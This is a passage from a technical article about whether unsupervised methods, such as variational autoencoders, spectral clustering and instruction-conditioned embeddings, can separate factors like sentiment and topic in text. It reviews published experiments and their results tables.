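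A VAE also departs slightly from the premise that training depends only on $p(x)$. It maximises a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, and its encoder usually describes the uncertainty in each coordinate separately. Suppose a text determines sentiment to within a standard deviation of 0.1 and formality to within 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, the errors in the new codes are correlated, which such an encoder cannot represent. If the true posterior is Gaussian, the bound falls by $\log 2.6$, or about 0.96 nats per text, although $p(x)$ has not changed. Training therefore favours the original axes. This preference disappears when the two uncertainties are equal, and it is for the axes along which the encoder can best represent the uncertainty, whether or not people have names for them.

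The least realistic assumption for text is that the codes are independent. If critics like comedies more than horror films, genre and sentiment are correlated, and a model with independent codes cannot have one code that matches genre and another that matches sentiment. Locatello and colleagues proved their theorem only for independent priors, though they expect a similar result for others. Allowing the codes to depend on each other in unknown ways would only increase the number of possible codes that fit the text equally well.

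The theorem is about which solutions exist, but training might still reach the disentangled ones more often than the rest. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also ran a large experiment.

### Twelve thousand models of images

The experiment covered six methods, each a VAE modified to encourage disentanglement. The β-VAE multiplies the penalty for departing from the prior by a number β. Others penalise statistical dependence between the coordinates of the code. Locatello and colleagues trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds (different random starting points) per setting, on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models.

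They scored the results with six measures of disentanglement, all of which require knowing the true factors. One of them, the mutual information gap, finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about each factor. It subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, divides by the total information in the factor, and averages the result over all factors. In the four-word corpus, the pair ($a$, $b$) scores 1. The pair ($a$, $a$ XOR $b$) scores 0.5, because neither of its bits alone carries any information about the topic. Two Gaussian codes rotated by 45 degrees score 0, because both coordinates carry the same amount of information about each factor.

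The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. As intended, stronger penalties generally made codes drawn from the encoder less correlated. But rotated Gaussian codes are uncorrelated too, so low correlation is weak evidence of disentanglement.

Choosing a good model afterwards proved just as hard, because the quantities available without labels, such as reconstruction error and the training objective, had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also took the setting that had scored best in one labelled trial and compared it with a randomly chosen model. On the same data set and measure but with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, not much better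 than chance, when the measure was different too. Locatello's later thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), reports that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to train and select disentangled models.

All of these data sets consisted of images, mostly artificial ones such as pictures of cars and simple shapes. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, and found that the measures sometimes differ in what counts as disentangled. The theorem applies to any kind of data, but the percentages describe only the models and images tested.

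### Sentences with known factors

Tests on text have been much smaller. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, generated 720,000 sentences with four known factors from templates such as "in [year], [name] was a [occupation] in [city]". They also built a larger dataset with more varied grammar. They trained several kinds of VAE five times each, without factor labels. Average scores differed little between models, and scores varied a lot between runs of the same model, so no model was clearly best. Zhang and colleagues take this to confirm the image results.

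Besides the problem of equivalent codes, some models may have failed to separate the factors because they left most of their code unused. On the template sentences, the ordinary VAE made almost no use of its code, and the β-VAEs used only about one of their four coordinates. One active coordinate cannot keep four factors apart, regardless of the theorem. A model that pushed its codes towards sparsity (most coordinates near zero for any text) did best on the templates, with seven top-three scores. On the more varied sentences it had one, while a plain autoencoder with no prior had three.

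The same paper shows that a code's score depends heavily on the measure. Zhang and colleagues constructed an ideal code by hand, with one coordinate for each of four factors. Three measures gave it 100 out of 100, the mutual information gap gave it 81, and another gave it less than 5. When they spread each factor over two coordinates, the mutual information gap fell to about 6, although no coordinate mixed two factors.

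Mercatali and Freitas (2021), in *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, obtained better results with discrete codes. They argued that tense, gender and negation are discrete, so their codes should be too. On a set of 37,000 sentences annotated with nine factors, they changed one code at a time and read the output. Their model could change eight of the nine factors without affecting the others, compared with seven for the best continuous model. A discrete model that was not trained to keep its codes independent could change only two in this way, so discrete codes alone were not enough.

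Mercatali and Freitas gave their model the number of factors and the number of values for each, including three for tense and 1,100 for the combination of verb and object. This information came from outside the raw text, even though no sentence was labelled during training. It cannot have fully determined which factors the model learned, because six of the nine have two values each, and the XOR argument applies to any two of those that are independent and evenly balanced. The decoder or the training process presumably made the model more likely to learn the grammatical factors than mixtures of them. That is compatible with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee of success but not success on particular data.

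They also tested the model on Yelp reviews, using a parser to extract five factors: gender, tense, negation, and the number of the subject and of the object. The model's mutual information gap was 0.49, compared with 0.33 for the next best model. Sentiment was not one of the five factors, so the score does not measure whether any code captured it.

*Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025), a survey, lists later tests on other kinds of text, including dictionary definitions and chains of reasoning. Several of these tests use the same measures, so they also need known factors. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) proposes an index that researchers can compute without known factors, but presents it only as a proxy. Such an index can give high scores to codes whose coordinates are well separated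 from one another, but without information about sentiment, it cannot show whether one of those coordinates represents sentiment.

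## Which grouping an unlabelled method finds first

Exact ties like the one between topic and sentiment in the four-word reviews are unlikely in real corpora. Usually one grouping accounts for more of the variation in the texts than the others, and the method returns that grouping. A grouping's prominence is the amount of variation it accounts for, as measured by the method, and a prominent grouping may not be the one anybody wants.

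### One more word about the topic

As the earlier example showed, a third topic word breaks the tie between topic and sentiment. Suppose the new word is "author" for books and "actor" for films, which makes five words in all. The topic code then determines three words and leaves two to chance, while the sentiment code does the reverse. For "novel pages author great loved" they give

$$\text{topic: }\ \tfrac12\times1^3\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^2=\tfrac18\qquad\qquad \text{sentiment: }\ \tfrac12\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^3\times1^2=\tfrac1{16}$$

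A model that groups reviews by topic gives each review twice the probability that a model grouping them by sentiment does. Over 1,000 reviews the ratio is $2^{1000}$, so a larger corpus only makes training more certain to group by topic, even though the opinions are just as easy to read.

Clustering methods that do not use probabilities also group reviews by topic first. The k-means algorithm, for example, forms groups whose members lie close to their group's average. If each review is a row of five zeros and ones, splitting by topic removes 60% of the variance, compared with 40% for splitting by sentiment.

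The ranking depends on choices made before training. Deleting "author" and "actor" from the vocabulary makes the groupings tie again, and deleting "novel" and "film" as well puts sentiment ahead. The model matters too, since a decoder that can represent whole reviews without the code fits them equally well with either grouping, even with the extra word.

### Cutting a network of documents

Dasgupta and Ng (2009), in *Topic-wise, Sentiment-wise, or Otherwise?*, argued that a clustering algorithm with no information about the user's intention will group documents only along the most prominent dimension. They used spectral clustering, which treats a collection as a network of documents. The strength of the link between two documents is the number of distinct words they share. The algorithm looks for a way to split the network in two that keeps the total strength of the cut links low.

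That aim alone would favour splitting off a single odd document, because one document has few links to sever. The usual remedy is to minimise the normalised cut:

$$\mathrm{NCut}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{assoc}(A)}+\frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{assoc}(B)}$$

Here $\mathrm{cut}(A,B)$ is the total strength of the links between the two groups, and $\mathrm{assoc}(A)$ is the total strength of all links from documents in $A$, including links to other documents in $A$.

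In a large corpus with equal numbers of the four five-word reviews, praise for a book shares five words with other praise for books, three with complaints about books, two with praise for films and none with complaints about films. Splitting by topic therefore cuts 2 of every 10 units of link strength, which gives a normalised cut of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Splitting by sentiment cuts 3 of every 10, for a normalised cut of 0.6. The parity grouping, which groups praise for books with complaints about films, cuts 5 of every 10, for a normalised cut of 1.

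Finding the best cut exactly is impractical for a large network. Spectral clustering relaxes the problem by letting each document take any number, rather than one of two values marking its side of the cut. The relaxed problem can be solved exactly, and its solution is an eigenvector of a matrix built from the link strengths (a list of numbers that the matrix rescales without otherwise changing). The first eigenvector puts all the documents in one group, so it does not split them. The second gives the best split, the third gives the best split orthogonal to the second, and so on. The algorithm then divides the documents into those with high values and those with low ones.

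In the five-word corpus, the second eigenvector corresponds to topic and the third to sentiment. An algorithm that stops at the second eigenvector does not output the sentiment grouping, even though the same calculation produces it.

### Five collections of reviews

In their later journal article, Dasgupta and Ng tested this on five collections of 2,000 reviews, with each collection half positive and half negative. One contained film reviews, and the others Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. For comparison, they added newsgroup posts about cryptography and politics, to be separated by topic. The table gives the percentage of documents grouped correctly. Guessing would give about 50% on the reviews.

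| Collection | Second eigenvector | Eigenvector that people chose | Classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography and politics (by topic) | 93.7 | 93.7 | 99.3 |
| Films (by sentiment) | 70.9 | 70.9 | 86.1 |
| Kitchen goods (by sentiment) | 69.7 | 69.7 | 81.7 |
| Books (by sentiment) | 58.9 | 69.5 | 79.3 |
| DVDs (by sentiment) | 55.3 | 70.8 | 77.6 |
| Electronics (by sentiment) | 50.8 | 65.8 | 80.6 |

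The second eigenvector separated the newsgroup topics almost perfectly. It did moderately well on sentiment for films and kitchen goods, poorly for books and DVDs, and no better than guessing for electronics. Dasgupta and Ng conclude that sentiment was not the most prominent dimension in the book, DVD and electronics collections.

They give two reasons why sentiment is hard to detect in reviews. The first is that much of a review is description. In their example, a review of a history of Latin American independence recounts where the book starts, where it ends and what it covers, and only "classic", "great book" and "cleverly" express an opinion. The second is that reviews mix praise and blame. Another reviewer reports that a product made the sound "a little better" but that the CDs still skip, so the review contains positive words although its verdict is negative. Electronics reviews often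 give good and bad points for each feature in this way. Description and mixed opinions both weaken the links between reviews that reach the same verdict, and description also strengthens the links between reviews of similar products.

The choice of which words to count can favour one grouping. Dasgupta and Ng had discarded the most common 1.5% of the vocabulary. When they put those words back, the second eigenvector's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 70.6% on the newsgroup topics and from 70.9% to 54.3% on film sentiment. When they kept only words from a hand-made list of positive and negative terms, sentiment came first in all five review collections, but accuracy was between 60% and 69%, lower in every collection than the best eigenvector achieved with the fuller vocabulary. A general word list omits words that express an opinion only in one domain, and some apparently neutral words may help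 to indicate sentiment.

### Choosing an eigenvector by reading words

Dasgupta and Ng let people choose among the second to fifth eigenvectors instead of changing the vocabulary. To describe each eigenvector, they took the one-eighth of reviews with the highest values and the one-eighth with the lowest, since reviews near zero tend to be ambiguous. They trained a classifier to tell these two sets apart and listed the 100 words it weighted most heavily towards each set. Five graduate students read the lists, knowing that the intended dimension was sentiment.

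For books, the second eigenvector separated words such as "history", "reference" and "business" from "plot", "character" and "ending". This looks more like a division between non-fiction and novels than one between good and bad books. The fourth eigenvector separated "loved", "enjoyed" and "excellent" from "waste", "bad" and "money", and all five students chose it as the sentiment dimension. All five also chose the third eigenvector for DVDs and electronics and the second for films, while four chose the second for kitchen goods. They took five to six minutes to find the right dimension.

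Accuracy rose by about 15 points for DVDs and electronics and by about 11 for books. It didn't change for films and kitchen goods, where the students had chosen the eigenvector the algorithm would have used anyway.

The user's choice of eigenvector is a form of supervision, which is why Dasgupta and Ng call their method semi-supervised. The user supplies at most three bits of information, two by picking one of four eigenvectors and one by saying which of its two word lists is positive. Picking the eigenvector selects a grouping, and identifying the positive list prevents the labels from being swapped. A classifier that could also learn from the unlabelled reviews needed labels for about 275 documents per collection, on average, to match the method's accuracy.

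Three bits of information are so effective because the clustering has already sorted the reviews, and the user only has to pick from a short list of groupings. The list also limits the result. The students would never have seen sentiment if it had been the ninth eigenvector, and even the eigenvectors they chose scored below the fully trained classifier, by 12 to 15 points on films, kitchen goods and electronics and by 7 to 10 points on books and DVDs.

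A program can supply this information instead of a person reading the lists. When a program compared each eigenvector's words with the list of positive and negative terms, it picked the same eigenvector as the students in all five collections. Dasgupta and Ng also tried matching the words against the sentiment eigenvector that people had already identified in another collection. This worked for 9 of the 20 pairs of collections, including films to DVDs but not films to electronics. Reviewers use words such as "boring" to judge both films and DVDs, whereas complaints about electronics are more likely to mention returns and repairs.

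### Several groupings of one corpus

Keeping all the top eigenvectors gives several groupings of the same documents. Dasgupta and Ng tested this by merging pairs of collections into corpora of 4,000 reviews, where they could score the groupings by both product type and sentiment.

| Merged corpus | Product type, second eigenvector | Sentiment, second eigenvector | Sentiment, chosen eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
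| Films and DVDs | 77.1 | 54.4 | 71.4 |
| Books and DVDs | 77.8 | 52.3 | 68.8 |
| DVDs and electronics | 94.2 | 50.9 | 61.1 |
| Films and kitchen goods | 99.3 | 50.0 | 59.2 |

Product type came first every time, and all five students recognised it. Sentiment was harder to find when the products had little in common. People praise films and kitchen goods in different words, so the two sets of favourable reviews are only weakly linked.

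In the corpus of books and DVDs, the students found two eigenvectors that seemed to represent sentiment. One separated praise for DVDs from complaints about books, and the other separated praise for books from complaints about DVDs. Each mixed sentiment with product type, much like the codes rotated by 45 degrees.

A prominent grouping may not have a name. Dasgupta and Ng, in *Mining Clustering Dimensions*, showed ten new judges word lists for five collections without suggesting labels. None could interpret the second eigenvector for books, but all ten labelled the fourth "sentiment". Most judges thought the second eigenvector for DVDs separated subjective reviews from objective ones. Another group of students had proposed 13 ways to divide the five collections, and the eigenvectors recovered 77% of them.

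### Sentiment in modern embeddings

Clustering programs now usually start from embeddings rather than word counts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Embeddings represent opinions much better than word counts, but sentiment is still not prominent in them.

In *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, Moghadasi (2026) tested eleven embedding models from 2021 to 2026 on sentences from film reviews. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled embeddings, identified sentiment with up to 91.3% accuracy. But sentiment hardly affected the similarity between embeddings, which clustering and search use. On average, two sentences with the same sentiment scored only 0.003 to 0.064 higher in similarity than two with opposite sentiments, on a scale where identical directions score 1.

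Moghadasi also measured something close to prominence, the share of an embedding's total variance that lies along the line from the average negative sentence to the average positive one. This share was between 2.4% and 6.7% in the four models with published figures, compared with 40% in the five-word corpus. Moghadasi calls sentiment "dilute, not hidden". A plausible cause is that developers train these models to match texts on the same subject, and "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" match almost perfectly in subject.

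Topic did not score high on the similarity measure either. In three of the models its margin was between 0.02 and 0.08, but that was still four to five times the margin for sentiment in tweets.

### Stating the criterion in words

A user can ask a language model to group texts by a named attribute. In *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models*, Yamada and Zhang (2025) give the model a text and ask it to express the text in one word "in terms of" some criterion. The embedding is the model's internal state just before it would write that word. They tested this on 5,000 Amazon reviews, each labelled with one of 31 product categories and one of five star ratings. The scores below are V-measures, which run from 0 to 100 and are high when each cluster contains a single label and each label falls in a single cluster.

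| Embedding | Criterion in the prompt | Product category | Star rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE, an older unsupervised model | None | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, one-word prompt | None | 9.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, one-word prompt | Named | 30.5 | 34.1 |

Without a criterion, SimCSE did better than Llama on category but far worse on rating, so which attribute is most prominent depends on the method as well as the corpus. Llama's single word for a review was presumably often a verdict, which already reflected the rating. Naming the criterion in the prompt therefore added 21 points for category but only 3 for rating.

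Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, designed an experiment that nearly isolates the effect of the instruction. They used 2,144 news articles labelled by topic and country. They gave a language model each article followed by a question, either "What is the topic of news?" or "Where did the news happen?", and recorded the attention weight it gave each word of the article when it was about to answer. They then passed these weights to a separate embedding model, which did not receive the question and used the weights only to set how much each word counted.

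The combined V-measure for topic and location rose from 54–57 to 65–69, depending on the embedding model. A probe could already read the location from the original embeddings with 94% to 96% accuracy, and reweighting the words changed that accuracy by less than a point. But the V-measure for location rose by 15 to 27 points, because the question made location more prominent in embeddings that already contained it. Luo and Chatziafratis write that their method can select information but not add it. For instance, it can't pass on the language model's knowledge of which country a city is in. In four of the five embedding models, the gain for location was two to six times larger when the article named the country or its people.

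Selection can also make information easier to read. In one test, a probe had to identify the type of one entity in sentences that mention several people, places or organisations. Concentrating on the relevant words raised its accuracy by 3 to 11 points, because averaging over the whole sentence had diluted the information.

The instruction determines which grouping the method finds, as the students' choice of eigenvector did. It comes from outside the corpus, and it works only because the language model has already learned what words like "topic" and "location" mean. Luo and Chatziafratis found that most of the models gave much smaller gains before instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Clustering by a stated criterion may need no labelled reviews, but it relies on supervision from that earlier training.

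An embedding model can group texts by their most prominent attribute even when instructed to use another. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, asked an instruction-following embedding model to group 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by style of reasoning. It grouped them by subject, into problems about time, money and counting objects. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split a language model's activations into features with short descriptions, and kept the 500 features whose descriptions were closest to "step by step reasoning". Clustering on those features separated solutions written as a sequence of steps ("first", "then") from solutions written as a chain of reasons ("so", "since"). On 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and style, the ordinary and instruction-following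 embeddings again produced topic clusters, while selecting features separated each attribute more precisely.

*Focusing Condition* (2026) similarly reports that even when the prompt includes a criterion, the embedding often remains entangled with the general-purpose one. It proposes computing a second embedding with the criterion masked out and using that to steer the first towards the criterion.

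Other systems give the criterion to a language model that helps form the groups. In *ClusterFusion* (2025), adding domain knowledge and the user's preferences to the prompt raised accuracy on one specialised dataset from 53.8% to 66.0%. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) uses a team of language-model agents that accept an optional description of the wanted grouping. On seven benchmarks, its average agreement with the reference groups was 47% higher than that of the best earlier method, though this figure does not isolate the effect of the description. A user can also point to examples. In *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces* (2026), an analyst picks out a few positive and negative reviews, a language model describes what they have in common, and the system uses those descriptions to rearrange a map of all the reviews by sentiment.

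The wording of a criterion can matter as much as the decision to state one. In Yamada and Zhang's tests on a separate set of Amazon reviews, the phrase "the star rating" scored 34.1 against the true ratings, "the star" scored 26.2 and "the five-level rating" scored 21.3. They chose the best phrase for each model by comparing its clusters with labelled reviews. A user without labels would have had to judge from the clusters alone whether the model had grouped the reviews by rating.

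## Sentiment in variational autoencoders trained without labels

Clustering only sorts existing reviews, but a VAE can also generate new ones, so researchers can change its latent code and check whether the sentiment of the output changes. This test is informative only if the decoder uses the code, and text decoders often do not use it.

### Why decoders ignore the code

The unused codes that Bowman and colleagues found are an example of posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the prior for every text. A rough calculation for sentiment suggests why collapse is so common. If half the reviews in a corpus are favourable, giving the decoder the sentiment in advance saves at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, per review. That is small compared with the roughly 100 nats that Bowman's models needed for a newswire sentence. A decoder that is given the preceding words can also soon infer the sentiment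 without the code.

Using the code has a cost too. Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi (2018), in *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation*, split the average KL penalty into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(c\mid x)\,\|\,p(c))\big]=I(c;x)+\mathrm{KL}(q(c)\,\|\,p(c))$$

Here $q(c)$ is the average of the encoder's outputs over all texts, and $I(c;x)$ is the mutual information between code and text, which measures how much the code reveals about the text. Every nat of information in the code therefore adds a nat to the penalty. If the decoder can model whole reviews by itself, the improvement in reconstruction from a sentiment code can at best equal the added penalty, as it did in the four-word corpus.

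In practice, the decoder usually learns to rely on the preceding words and ignore the code, because those words are useful from the start, while codes from an untrained encoder are mostly noise. Bowman and colleagues explain that once this happens, almost no training signal reaches the encoder, so the codes stay uninformative.

They used two remedies. The first was to raise the weight of the KL penalty gradually from zero to one. The code held a lot of information early in training, lost much of it as the penalty grew, and then slowly regained some. The second was word dropout, which replaces some of the preceding words with an "unknown" marker during training so that the decoder has to rely on the code. Hiding more words increased the information in the code but worsened the model's fit to the text. When they hid every word, the samples were no longer plausible English.

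Even when the decoder used the code, the code did not separate opinions well. It mostly captured the number of words and their parts of speech, with some information about topic. Sentences of opposite sentiment, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", could have similar codes.

Remedies for collapse include reweighting the KL penalty, matching $q(c)$ to the prior and using more flexible encoders, and *λ-VAE* (2026) adds a newer one. Other researchers follow Wang, Blei and Cunningham in connecting collapse with identifiability. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, call identifiability of the code the key to avoiding collapse, though they tested their method on images. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) traces collapse to a problem already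 present in linear factor models, where a limited number of measurements leaves the values of the hidden factors uncertain. However, preventing collapse only ensures that the code carries some information, which could be the sentence's length rather than its sentiment.

### A sentiment coordinate that fails as a control

Xu and colleagues trained a VAE on Yelp restaurant reviews, reducing the weight of the KL penalty to 0.35 and giving the encoder extra training. The model used its latent code. One of the code's 80 coordinates predicted sentiment, but changing that coordinate was a poor way to control the sentiment of the generated text.

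Xu and colleagues needed labels to find the latent coordinate that best predicted sentiment. They subtracted each coordinate's average, used the sign of the result to classify labelled validation reviews, and kept the most accurate coordinate. They then encoded test sentences, shifted this coordinate towards the opposite sentiment, and decoded the result.

They scored the new sentences in two ways. A separate classifier, trained on labelled reviews, measured how often they had the intended sentiment. BLEU measured how many short word sequences each new sentence shared with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows both scores for a VAE with ordinary training and for the one with extra encoder training.

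| Size of the move | Accuracy, ordinary | BLEU, ordinary | Accuracy, extra training | BLEU, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 51.0 | 4.0 | 26.8 | 27.9 |
| Two standard deviations | 78.4 | 1.5 | 57.5 | 11.7 |
| To the extreme value | 98.2 | 0.6 | 88.1 | 4.6 |

Neither accuracy nor BLEU is enough alone. Copying the original sentence gives a BLEU of 100 but an accuracy of 1.8. A model that answers every review with "Great!" or "Terrible!" gets nearly perfect accuracy, and Xu and colleagues found that a heavier KL penalty could easily produce such a model. Sentences rewritten by people scored 70.1 for accuracy and 25.3 for BLEU. The VAE with extra training matched that BLEU only when the latent code was moved too little to change the sentiment of most sentences. By the time its accuracy passed that of the human rewrites, it had lost nearly all of the original wording.

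The ordinary VAE had a BLEU of only 4.0 even after the smallest move. It probably reconstructed sentences badly to begin with, so its low scores are weak evidence of the effect of moving the coordinate.

### Codes the decoder has never seen

Xu and colleagues blame empty regions in the space of codes. During training, the decoder receives only codes that the encoder produces for real reviews, so it learns to decode only the parts of the space that $q(c)$ covers. Suppose a complaint about pizza has a low value on the sentiment coordinate. Raising that value while holding the other 79 coordinates fixed may give a combination that no training review had, and that the decoder was therefore never trained to turn into praise for pizza.

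As evidence, they estimated the density of $q(c)$ from the training reviews and compared the codes of 1,000 test sentences before and after the move. The further they moved the coordinate, the less probable the codes became. They also used a method from topology to check whether the well-covered part of the space was in one piece. It was for a VAE trained on images of handwritten characters, but for the text VAE it consisted of many separate pieces at every scale they examined.

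Empty regions cause a different failure from non-identifiability. In the XOR example, flipping the sentiment bit turned praise for a film into a complaint about a book. The decoder had been trained on that combination of bits many times and produced a good review, but the bit controlled topic as well as sentiment. In an empty region, changing a coordinate that tracks sentiment well may still produce nonsense, because the decoder was not trained on codes from that region. Filling the empty regions would help with the nonsense but would not stop a coordinate from mixing sentiment with topic.

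The fall in BLEU is consistent with both empty regions in the latent space and mixed coordinates, since changing a mixed coordinate alters the content as well as the sentiment. The density measurements are stronger evidence for empty regions, but they do not rule out some mixing.

Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, dispute part of this explanation. They examined the decoder instead of the encoder, and defined a hole as a place where a small step in the code causes an unusually large change in the output. They found holes everywhere in five kinds of VAE trained on four text datasets, and models with more holes produced worse text. But codes inside the holes could still carry information useful to the decoder, so the holes were not empty in that sense. The link between erratic regions and poor output is therefore well supported, but it is less certain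 that the regions are erratic because they are empty.

### Confining the code to a triangle

Xu and colleagues' solution was to confine part of the code to a small region and make the training reviews fill it. They divided the code into 16 coordinates for the main attribute and 64 for everything else needed to reconstruct the sentence. The encoder must place the mean of the 16-coordinate part inside a triangle:

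$$\mu=p_1e_1+p_2e_2+p_3e_3,\qquad p_i\geq 0,\qquad p_1+p_2+p_3=1$$

The model learns the three corners $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and the encoder computes the proportions $p_i$ from the review. To change a sentence's sentiment, a user replaces this part of its code with one of the corners and keeps the other 64 coordinates unchanged.

Two additions to the training objective keep the triangle useful. The first pushes the corners to be at right angles to one another as seen from the origin, each with a squared length of 100. The centre of the triangle, the point closest to the origin, then has a squared length of 33, so the KL penalty, before weighting, cannot fall below 16.7 nats, and the encoder cannot return the prior. The encoder could still put every review at the centre, which would make the code uninformative. The second addition therefore rewards the encoder for giving each review a position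 that differs from those of randomly chosen reviews, which spreads the reviews across the triangle.

The resulting model scored 60.2 for accuracy and 33.7 for BLEU. The earlier VAE had a similar accuracy, 57.5, but a BLEU of only 11.7. Both additions were necessary. Without the condition on the corners, accuracy fell to 10.8 because the same corner came to represent both sentiments. Without the spreading term, it fell to 12.3, and the decoder could not generate text properly from the corners.

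The rewritten sentences varied in quality. "This place is super yummy!" became "this place is super slow and watered down", a reasonable reversal. But a complaint that part of a venue lacked room became "there is definitely an authentic dinner in that part". In a second comparison, the model scored 66.7 and 35.5, while the most accurate model trained on labelled reviews scored 88.1 and 36.7.

### How much supervision the triangle used

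Xu and colleagues call the result "the first success in unsupervised learning of controllable representations for text". No labels affected the network's weights, but the system depended on other information from outside the reviews.

Xu and colleagues chose three corners for the reviews, after also considering five and ten. They gave the encoder pretrained GloVe word vectors, which represent each word by a list of numbers learned from a much larger body of text. The 16-coordinate part received only the average of a review's word vectors, which preserves its general vocabulary but not its word order. When they replaced this average with a recurrent network that read the raw text, the model placed every review at the same corner. Their design choices use no sentiment labels, but they make it easier for the triangle to represent a review's overall character than its exact wording.

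To match corners to sentiments, Xu and colleagues encoded ten positive and ten negative sentences and picked the corner with the highest average proportion for each group. If both groups picked the same corner, the positive group took its second choice. There are six ways to assign "positive" and "negative" to two of three corners, so the twenty labels supplied at most 2.6 bits. This is close to the three bits that Dasgupta and Ng's students supplied by choosing an eigenvector and its positive end. For the earlier VAE, choosing one of 80 coordinates and its direction takes 7.3 bits, and they used a labelled validation set to do it.

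They also chose the weight of the KL penalty by reading generated sentences and judging how well these balanced changing the sentiment against preserving the content. This is supervision too, because it uses a person's knowledge of the intended attribute.

It is therefore accurate to say that the model was trained without labels, but only the fitting of its weights was unsupervised. A few labels were enough because they were used only to choose among groupings the model had already learned.

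The corpus largely determined those groupings. When Xu and colleagues trained the model with ten corners on news articles, the corners matched the topics of world news, sport, business, and science and technology. They matched about as well as a standard topic model did, with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 71 for both. The same method produced a control for sentiment when trained on restaurant reviews and a control for topic when trained on news, much as spectral clustering found whatever was most prominent in each collection.

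### Discrete codes for dialogue

Sentiment and emotion come in categories, so a discrete code might suit them better than a continuous one. Zhao and colleagues tried discrete codes on conversations, giving each utterance three codes with five possible values each, for 125 combinations. For example, "How are you?" became 1-4-2.

Ordinary VAE training again left the codes unused. Zhao and colleagues therefore removed $I(c;x)$ from the penalty and kept only the part that matches $q(c)$ to the prior, so the model was no longer penalized for storing information in the code. They trained one version to reconstruct the utterance and another to predict the utterances before and after it.

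To compare the codes with human labels, they used homogeneity, one half of the V-measure. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, define it as

$$h=1-\frac{H(a\mid c)}{H(a)}$$

where $H(a)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) about the label $a$, and $H(a\mid c)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the code is known. A score of 0 means that the code reveals nothing about the label, and 1 means that each value of the code contains only one label.

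A code can have perfect homogeneity even when texts with the same label are spread over several values. In the four-word corpus, a code with four values, one for each kind of review, has a homogeneity of 1 for sentiment, topic and parity. Completeness, the other half of the V-measure, measures how far each label stays within a single value, and here it is only 0.5. Rosenberg and Hirschberg point out that giving every item its own cluster guarantees perfect homogeneity. Zhao and colleagues still preferred homogeneity because their prior spreads utterances evenly over the values, so a frequent label has to occupy several of them.

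In *Dispersed Exponential Family Mixture VAEs for Interpretable Text Generation* (2019), Shi, Zhou and colleagues combined discrete and continuous codes, using a prior made of many bell curves, one for each value of the discrete code. Training tended to merge the curves into one, a failure called mode collapse, which can happen even when the continuous code carries information. They traced the collapse to a term in the objective that shrinks as the curves move together, and added another term to counteract it. On newswire text, this kept the curves apart but raised the model's loss from 99.4 to 104.3, so the more structured code fit the text less well.

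In *Latent Space Energy-Based Model of Symbol-Vector Coupling for Text Generation and Classification*, Pang and Wu (2021) learned a prior that ties a continuous vector to one of 125 symbols. They added a reward for mutual information between the vector and the symbol, which is high when the model uses all the symbols about equally and the vector predicts the symbol with high confidence.

All three groups tested their models on Daily Dialog, a set of 13,118 conversations in which people labelled each utterance with an emotion and an act (what the speaker is doing).

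| Model, with up to 125 code values | Homogeneity, act | Homogeneity, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete codes, reconstructing the utterance | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Discrete codes, predicting the neighbouring utterances | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Mixture of bell curves, ordinary training | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Mixture with counterweight and information term | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Symbols tied to vectors, no information term | 0.03 | 0.01 |
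| Symbols tied to vectors, with information term | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Most of the codes match emotion poorly, even though a large number of values tends to raise homogeneity. Only the model with Pang and Wu's information term does much better. That term does not involve emotion, so a general preference for clear-cut symbols was enough to improve the match. But the same symbols score about equally well for acts, so they do not represent emotion alone. Controlling emotion would still require labelled utterances to learn which of the 125 symbols go with which emotion.

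The training task also changes how the model groups utterances. When trained to predict neighbouring utterances, Zhao and colleagues' model would group "Can I get a restaurant" with "I am looking for a restaurant", because they occur in similar places in a conversation. The version trained to reconstruct the utterance may separate them, because the words differ. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls with 42 finer-grained acts, reconstruction matched the acts better, with a homogeneity of 0.48 against 0.33 for predicting neighbouring utterances. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the better objective depends on the kind of interpretation someone needs.

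For a set of conversations about navigation, weather and scheduling, two experts read five utterances from each combination of latent values and named the combination, for example "ask schedule info". Other people then read new utterances from the same combinations and judged that 71% to 75% of them fitted the names.

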